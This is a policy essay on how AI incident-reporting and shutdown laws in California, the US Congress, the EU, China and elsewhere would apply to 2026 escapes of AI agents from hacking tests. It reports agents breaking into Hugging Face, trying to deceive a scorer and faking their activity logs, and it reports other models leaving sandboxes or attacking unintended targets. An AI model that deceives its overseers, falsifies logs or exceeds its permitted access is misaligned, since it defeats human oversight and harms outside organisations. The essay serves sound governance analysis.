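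This is fair, but it needs a limit. Otherwise, anyone who imagined a terrible enough catastrophe could demand a ban without evidence. Uuk et al. recognise this problem and do not use the principle to call for a ban. They recommend better tests, independent assessors and incident reports, and warn regulators against taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

Lawmakers could also divide the burden of proof according to what each side can show. Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on a system's setting, the resources it can reach and its permissions, because researchers understand these much better than its inner tendencies. Although a developer cannot prove that a model will never try to break out, it can show which connections are open, why the model needs each permission, and how quickly staff can stop every copy. The law could require the developer to prove these things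 before a risky test or a release, and leave officials to prove any further danger. Stix and colleagues warn, however, that future systems may persuade people to give them too much access.

Dividing the burden this way makes sense as long as people can recover from a mistake. The case for making the developer prove safety is much stronger for a model that might be able to prevent recovery. But somebody has to decide which models those are, and Bengio and colleagues report that it is still difficult to say at what point a model becomes dangerous enough to justify compulsory measures. If officials first had to prove that a model had reached that point, they would face the same lack of evidence as before. A threshold based on training compute would remove the need for that proof, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

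## Do the legal definitions cover the events they are meant for?

A law's threshold determines which models it covers, but the law also needs a trigger, the event that obliges somebody to report, stop or pay. The July attack on Hugging Face is a good test of both because it is the kind of event these laws exist for and its facts are fairly well known. The most relevant facts are that nobody was injured, the known damage was small, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

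OpenAI is one of the largest AI developers in the world, so it should have met the size thresholds. Most of the difficulty comes from the conditions that trigger a duty, and from rules that tie a duty to a product being on sale.

### The state laws

Only California's SB 53 was in force in July, but the New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident identically. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with the four kinds of incident in that definition:

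- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception of the developer by a model to get around controls or monitoring.

Every item on this list except deception requires actual harm on a scale the attack did not reach. Deception counts without harm, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

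In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything. Investigators later found that agents had tried to deceive the automatic scorer. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs are the better evidence, because a false log can mislead the people monitoring a system, whereas the scorer only marked the test.

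KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, which is probably too broad a reading. ExploitGym measures hacking, and Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had not designed it to draw out deception or an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since a break-in that hurt nobody is far less serious than 50 deaths. One could answer that agents able to take over a company's servers could do far more damage if given a different task. But the developer first decides whether to report, and it has a strong incentive to prefer the narrower view. They also object that a company often cannot know whether an incident shows greater risk until somebody has investigated it. The report is supposed to provide that information, so requiring it beforehand makes little sense.

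California's officials took the narrow view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke about two weeks before the independent investigators published their findings, so his statement is weak evidence on the deception question. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

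According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, amendments shortly before the bill passed limited the categories for model weights and loss of control to cases of death or bodily injury. Under the earlier wording, California could have asked for a report simply because OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

Senator Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. His case is reasonable because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The behavior did not have to involve injury or deception. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, much as it could under SB 53.

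### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill defines loss of control more broadly, to include a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. The agents' attempts to cheat fit that description, but three other parts of the bill could still have excluded the attack.

The bill applies to a company that offers an expensive AI system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI never offered its internal research model to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale by 9 July 2026, but it was new that year and had earned nothing in 2025. If officials had to apply these conditions to each model separately, the bill would cover neither. It would also exclude almost every new model until at least the January after its release, although new models are usually the most capable.

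Another reading avoids this result. OpenAI presumably earned enough from an older model in 2025 to count as a covered company, and the definition of covered technology in the U.S. Congress text refers only to the cost of the computing used to develop a system. The duties could therefore extend to every sufficiently expensive model a covered company runs, released or not. Broadband Breakfast takes the narrower view that covered systems are those offered to third parties. The text supports the wider reading at least as well, but a company that wanted to avoid a report could reasonably argue for the narrower one.

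The exclusion of structured testing is a bigger problem. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in was arguably not red-teaming, because the bill defines that as structured testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI was not controlling the environment once its agents were on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the ExploitGym runs were still in progress, so the exclusion might still apply.

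Some exclusion makes sense because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests thousands of times and should not have to report each case. That reason does not apply when the behaviour harms an outsider. Congress could solve the problem by excluding only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act treats the two models differently. Its definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's internal model never went on the market, so the duties for models with systemic risk probably did not apply to it.

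The rules probably did apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming OpenAI also released it in Europe. The general release was on 9 July, one day after the agents got out and two days before they began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems. If OpenAI had released Sol a week later, there would have been a good argument that the rules covered neither model, even though the agents would have done the same thing to the same victim.

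Whether OpenAI owed the AI Office a report about Sol depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack fits none of these well. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, separately gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Sol's part in the attack was small, but agents running on it copied private data into a public dataset. A report was therefore arguably due by 25 July, five days after OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in. The Commission could not have fined the company for missing that date, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

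### The results side by side

The table also includes two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar. In the table, both models are assumed to exceed the thresholds for training compute and cost.

| Law or bill | Are the two models covered? | Is there a trigger? | Result for July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), with the same definition in New York and Illinois | Yes | Only deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably no report due |
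| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Autonomous conduct that demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Report probably due |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Depends on how officials apply the sales and revenue conditions | Unintended goal, but only outside structured testing | Uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Any loss of control, even without injury | Report due if this was a loss of control |
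| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Serious cybersecurity breach | Report on Sol arguably due |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Probably | Unauthorised cyberattack, as a warning sign | Restrictions probably apply |

The FRONTIER Act's result is less certain than it looks, because "loss of control" is used in more than one sense. In the strict sense, the attack was a breach of containment and not a loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the agents. But Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts the summer's break-ins among "loss-of-control incidents". A law that uses the term as a trigger has to specify which meaning applies.

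### What the thresholds miss

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it selected models by size. The July attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together, shows another weakness of that approach. Training compute is measured for a single model, so a threshold based on it doesn't reflect how many copies a company runs, how long they run, or whether they can communicate.

The cost of computing has the same weakness, and it also falls when prices fall. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger, especially for a model that is not for sale.

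OpenAI has called for national rules that are "mandatory, capability-based", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A capability threshold comes closest to what lawmakers care about, and it would cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But capability has to be measured, and the test can be the most dangerous moment. OpenAI's agents got loose while it was measuring hacking ability. Duties that begin only after the result is known do not cover the test. A law based on capability would therefore need some precautions that apply to any model its developer has reason to think might pass the threshold.

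### What the triggers miss

Harm is the easiest reporting trigger to prove but the least useful for a warning system. Arnold and Llerena note that if companies have to report only mass deaths or enormous damage, officials will learn little that they and the public do not already know.

Triggers that depend on intent or deception can apply before anyone is hurt, but they would probably not have covered the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that Claude had not broken out of a sandbox, since the internet connection was already open. The three organisations it entered had names very similar to those of the fictional targets in the test, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Claude was pursuing the goal it had been given, against the wrong computers, and did not need to deceive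 anyone. A definition that depends on escape would not have covered the break-ins either.

In all these incidents, a model got into an outsider's computer without permission. Such access is a simpler trigger than deception or an unintended goal, because investigators can usually establish it from server records without deciding what the model was trying to do.

### Why internal models fall through

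Many of these rules resemble product law, where a company's duties begin when it sells something, but AI can be more dangerous before it is sold. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will often be more capable than anything on the market, and may run with fewer safeguards. The gap could grow as companies use AI to speed up research, and governments would then know less and less about the most capable systems.

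OpenAI's explanation supports this. John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, told the hearing that three unusual conditions had combined: an improvised channel between test runs, a highly persistent model that existed only inside the company, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. He stressed that they were not typical of normal deployment. This should reassure OpenAI's customers, but it is also a good reason for a law to cover what happens before deployment.

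SB 53 does address internal use. The risks that large developers must assess include a model evading oversight inside the company, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out. Developers send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. But a summary of risks is a poor substitute for a prompt account of an actual break-in, and it may not reach the rest of government. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lets officials pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, though that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because these summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security.

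### OpenAI asks California for a tougher law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

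The request was a change for OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who has criticised OpenAI's record on such laws, welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The proposed wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Because it includes the word "could", it would apply even if no damage has occurred. But it would leave out some warning signs. In another case that OpenAI disclosed in July, a model under development escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Posting on a public site does not necessarily bypass anyone's security or expose confidential information. A duty to monitor also does not require a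 company to report what it finds. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June, but the state heard nothing about it.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, that the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. Legislators could largely avoid this by placing the monitoring duty only on developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but small companies with dangerous models would then be exempt. Kimura accepted that the rules might both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

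The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and SB 53's definition of an incident did not change. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require any developer to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

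In an executive order nine days later, Newsom asked state agencies to recommend further changes, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover the incidents large developers had recently reported. The resulting report, published in November, proposes wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also proposes letting officials order an emergency shutdown when there is a serious risk of losing control, without waiting for harm (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

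None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The shorter deadline would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after it connected its agents with the break-in. But an OpenAI team had noticed around 26 May that agents had obtained internet access without permission. If companies had to report such failures of containment, California could have heard about this one more than six weeks before the attack.

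Arnold and Llerena want the law to require reports of loss of control and model theft even if nobody is harmed. They would also include events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Deception would be enough to require a report, but an event could be reportable without it.

A rule this wide could produce more reports than officials can handle. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, but a model cheating on a test is not an emergency. They suggest periodic reports for most events and fast ones for the most severe. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. Separating events by where they happen would also help. Any unauthorised action on an outsider's system could require a prompt report,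 while attempts that stay inside the sandbox could go into a regular summary.

The reports also need more detail. Existing state laws require little beyond the date and a short description. Officials judging the July attack would have needed to know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers so that they can get this information without relying on a company's goodwill.

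They also want agencies to be able to refine the definitions by regulation as the technology changes. An early version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced it with annual recommendations from a state department, according to the California Legislature. Only a new statute can change the definition, so the carefully qualified wording of 2025 still applied after the events of 2026 had shown its limits.

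### Measuring capability by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of threshold. AI laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

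Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every word or fragment of a word). Testers record the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, take the geometric mean of these probabilities, and divide one by the result. Suppose the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

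This measure has advantages as a legal threshold. Testers can calculate it without giving the model tools or letting it act, so the measurement cannot turn into an attack. It also applies to models without customers or revenue, and it would reflect improvements in training methods that a compute threshold misses.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned to work through a long hacking task. He also thinks developers could easily game the measure, because under a limit they would benefit from a worse score, and making a model predict badly is much easier than making it predict well.

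Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The events of summer 2026 make this a serious drawback. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models after the attack on Hugging Face, and Representative Ro Khanna of California told Mission Local that reinforcement learning had caused the incident. Khanna was more certain than the evidence justifies, but a limit that encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning could make such incidents more likely.

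## Can one country's law work if others keep building?

A limit on AI capability agreed among American companies or enacted by Congress would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Opponents of strict rules conclude that a national limit would let a rival take the lead. Supporters answer that a system nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it, so rivals share an interest in limits.

### The race argument

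Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). He has also warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (The Business Times, *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). On this view, an American pause would leave the danger of losing control in place, because Chinese developers would carry on, and would add the danger of Chinese dominance.

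The Center for American Progress replies that the two governments don't need to trust each other, as long as both see the danger. A rogue system that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The think tank suspects that the party believes it can manage Chinese laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. China's state security minister warned in September that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could endanger Chinese infrastructure, though the warning was part of a general call for stronger AI security. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

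Each side's conclusion depends on what it expects the winner of the race to gain. If the winner would control its system, each country does better by building, whatever the other does, and neither can trust the other's promise to stop. If nobody could control such a system, coming first would bring no advantage, and both countries would want to stop as long as each could check that the other had stopped. Governments don't know which is true. A government that takes loss of control seriously may still race if it thinks defeat by its rival is more likely or worse.

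The objection is strong against a long pause but weak against most of the duties in American state laws, because a developer loses very little of its lead by reporting an incident or checking a test environment for an open internet connection.

### How long a lead would last

Prabhakar and colleagues report that Chinese developers are three to eight months behind American ones. If American developers stopped on 1 January and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Chinese developers would reach the same level roughly between April and September. People in the United States could then download Chinese models that American companies were not allowed to surpass.

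The real delay might be longer, because some of China's speed may come from following American companies. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. If it is true, Chinese firms would slow down once there were no new American models to copy. They are also short of advanced chips. Even so, an American pause looks long enough to write safety rules but much too short to solve the control problem.

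A country's law can also reach foreign companies that sell there, but experts disagree about how much this achieves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both positions on the EU's rules. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare full risk documents only for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) points out that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Iradukunda's argument is stronger on loss of control, because a developer cannot contain a model for Europeans only. But on either view, the EU has no power over a laboratory that sells nothing there.

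### China's rules

China has officially recognised the danger since September 2024. A safety framework issued under the guidance of its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 followed a year later. Government technical bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It describes how a system might seek power after a sudden leap in intelligence, and makes "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. It grades systems by their intelligence and scale of use, and calls for circuit breakers under human authority. But the framework is nonbinding, as Compliance Week notes. In 2025, China added a clause on AI to its existing cybersecurity law rather than pass a general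 AI law.

Chinese regulators prefer narrow rules for particular technologies, an approach that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) calls "small-incision". Several measures from 2026 bear on control:

- In May the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk.
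- Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says it would be the world's first, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).
- On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover the core technology of models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

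ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register such exports while the ministry considers the draft. The ministry says the controls would help keep AI under human control, but the danger it describes is misuse by attackers. The controls would exempt open-source technology that is already public, and they would not stop a company from building anything in China.

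China is also extending its emergency-response system to advanced AI, though its arrangements for prevention and warning are unfinished, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that research into broader AI legislation was accelerating, but this is still far from a bill.

Beijing takes loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but it might not accept a slowdown. When American technology leaders called for one, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering".

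### Britain and the other middle powers

Schwab and her co-authors studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but are influential as markets or regional rule-makers, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found up to 30 July 2026 were binding law.

Loss of control appears in 11 provisions on risk assessment. Five of these, all in EU instruments, apply before a model's release. Another four assign the assessment to a public authority. South Korea also has binding, economy-wide duties on AI companies to assess risks, but its law doesn't mention loss of control. Only four of the 136 provisions on evaluation cover tests of whether people can stop or override a system. Three are in an assessment framework for government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, and one is in Indian guidelines.

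The rules that restrict dangerous behaviour take four different forms:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans.
- New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's Code of Practice commits companies not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable.

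No two of these share a threshold or a trigger, so one government could comply with its own version and still allow what another forbids.

Britain has promised more than it has enacted. Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Two years later, Schwab and colleagues found no binding British duty to assess the systemic risks of such models. The AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, but it has no statutory mandate and cannot require a developer to change anything. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

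Britain's position has some advantages. Companies may share more with testers who cannot punish them, and the institute has built expertise that a regulator would need. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

### Proposals for a treaty

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 recognised the control problem but isn't binding. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding international treaty, but it covers AI in general and doesn't mention loss of control.

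The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to reach a political agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Red lines are uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Schwab and her colleagues examined whether existing national rules could serve as a basis for these prohibitions and concluded that they largely could not. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions they found, 27 included no way to detect a breach. Governments could still write new, better rules, but they now look unlikely to meet the deadline because Trump opposes global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

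MIRI's 2025 draft treaty is much more specific. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal but monitored. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, send inspectors, and use their intelligence services to look for secret sites. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

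The cluster limit follows from the training limit. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Hidden clusters below the limit would therefore be of little use for a banned training run unless someone linked many of them together.

Better methods are the main threat to this design, because they let developers build the same model with less computing power. The draft's research ban is meant to address this, but it would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count machines but can't detect an idea for a more efficient algorithm that a researcher keeps secret. MIRI accepts that progress in AI could weaken the agreement and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

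### How countries could check on each other

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building a check on chip use into the hardware. Each AI chip would have a second processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done or will do, for example that it has stayed within an agreed limit. A secure enclosure would protect both, and the device would disable itself if somebody tampered with it.

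Neither country would trust a processor that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rival blocs could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, which Aarne and Petrie consider tolerable.

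An international body would also oversee production, keep a register of factories, chips and data centers, and take a random sample of finished devices apart. If it tests a share *p* of all devices, and somebody has slipped in *n* compromised ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testing one device in 1,000 gives these results:

| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one |
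|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The sampling works well against a secret project to train a large model, because that takes thousands of chips. It is nearly useless against theft of a finished model, because a thief might need to compromise only one device. Aarne and Petrie would add other defences, such as sending devices to customers at random so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.

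The hardest technical problem is the physical enclosure. Engineers can check a processor's logic after the fact, but they cannot similarly prove that an enclosure will keep out a determined government. Existing commercial protections are mostly designed to stop weaker attackers. Chips already in use lack the extra processor, so governments would have to find and monitor them separately. Proving that a training run stayed below a limit also doesn't show that the resulting model will obey people.

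### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

The two governments discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, although much of the contact concerned trade.

- In May, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing, with AI on the agenda.
- On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed in New York to set up a dialogue on common goals and threats.
- On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).
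- On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

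Bessent also expects the US and China to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries planned another summit for mid-December in Miami.

If American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A quick warning through the incident channel could prevent retaliation, but Washington could send one only if it knew that American agents were responsible. In July OpenAI took a week after an intrusion ended to work out that its own agents were behind it. The channel would therefore work better if each country's law required companies to monitor their tests and report break-ins promptly.

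None of these agreements slows development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says Beijing has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. There is suspicion in Beijing too. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling someone there how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A practical obstacle is that neither government has settled which agencies should handle frontier AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

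Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions: the two sides should separate genuine security threats from ordinary competition, and Washington should prove that its rules bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, citing state investigations and the audits in Illinois. That assessment is generous, because the audits don't start until 2028 and the federal testing framework is secret. Still, the condition makes the race with China a reason to regulate. If China wants to see American companies under enforceable rules before it restricts its own, an American law could make an agreement easier to reach.

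### Chips in exchange for a slowdown

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law and AI, sets out what the two sides might trade in such an agreement. It responds to an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants to restrict China's access to chips and also make a deal with it. His proposed deal would require testing before release, limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors, and let both countries pause together if the risks grew too high.

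LawAI argues that China would have no reason to limit its use of AI to find better algorithms while the United States kept the chips. That research can make up for China's shortage of chips and is its best chance of catching up. LawAI therefore proposes that China accept a ban on recursive self-improvement in exchange for access to the world's chips on equal terms with the United States. Until a deal is reached, Washington would keep its chip restrictions as leverage. This is almost the reverse of Sanders's data center bill, which would block chip exports to countries without comparable laws.

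The proposal compares itself to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, which both sides could accept because the treaties left neither side dominant. It acknowledges that Chinese systems might catch up with American ones or overtake them, and accepts parity as necessary for safety.

The argument about China's incentives is convincing, but the exchange would be lopsided because the United States could not take back chips it had delivered, whereas China could resume banned research in secret. Delivering the chips in stages would reduce the risk, and so would chips that stop working without a renewed licence, if engineers could make them secure enough. For now, the United States is moving away from such a deal. Its trade representative said in September that export controls were not part of the AI discussions, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department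 tightened them.

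## Who should hold these powers, and would courts uphold them?

The Commerce Department needed no new law to tighten its chip controls, and in June it had used similar powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline. People who agree that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous model still disagree about whether to trust officials with that power, because officials might use it against a company they dislike. The dispute has gone furthest in the United States, where Anthropic has sued the government over a related power, winning one case and losing another.

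### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Trump banned its products throughout the government. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

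In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the bans and one of the designations. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment requires. In her *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic while calling it a potential saboteur.

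On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions does not count as a supply-chain risk under the law (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

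The cases involved different laws, so both results could stand, but the judges disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. A shutdown order could lead to the same dispute, with the company claiming retaliation and officials citing safety, and a court might well defer to the officials.

The majority in Washington also worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A government may therefore want an off switch, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, but object to the company controlling it.

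### Safeguards in the shutdown bills

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each let a cabinet secretary stop a model, but they differ considerably in how they guard against abuse.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | Written facts and reasons for a final order, preliminary grounds for a provisional one | No written reasons owed to the company |
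| Proportionality | No general rule, but the Secretary must lift any part of an order that the danger no longer justifies | Expressly required |
| Notice before the order | Yes, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time | None |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which is renewable | None |
| Report to Congress | Within three days, and a general report every six months | Yes, but without a deadline |
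| Publication | Final orders, with redactions | None |
| Court review | Only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Available if the company asks within 60 days |

The FRONTIER Act is the more careful bill except on court review. It would bar courts from suspending a provisional order until the Secretary of Commerce had issued a final one, except on claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. That exception arguably does not cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won before Judge Lin.

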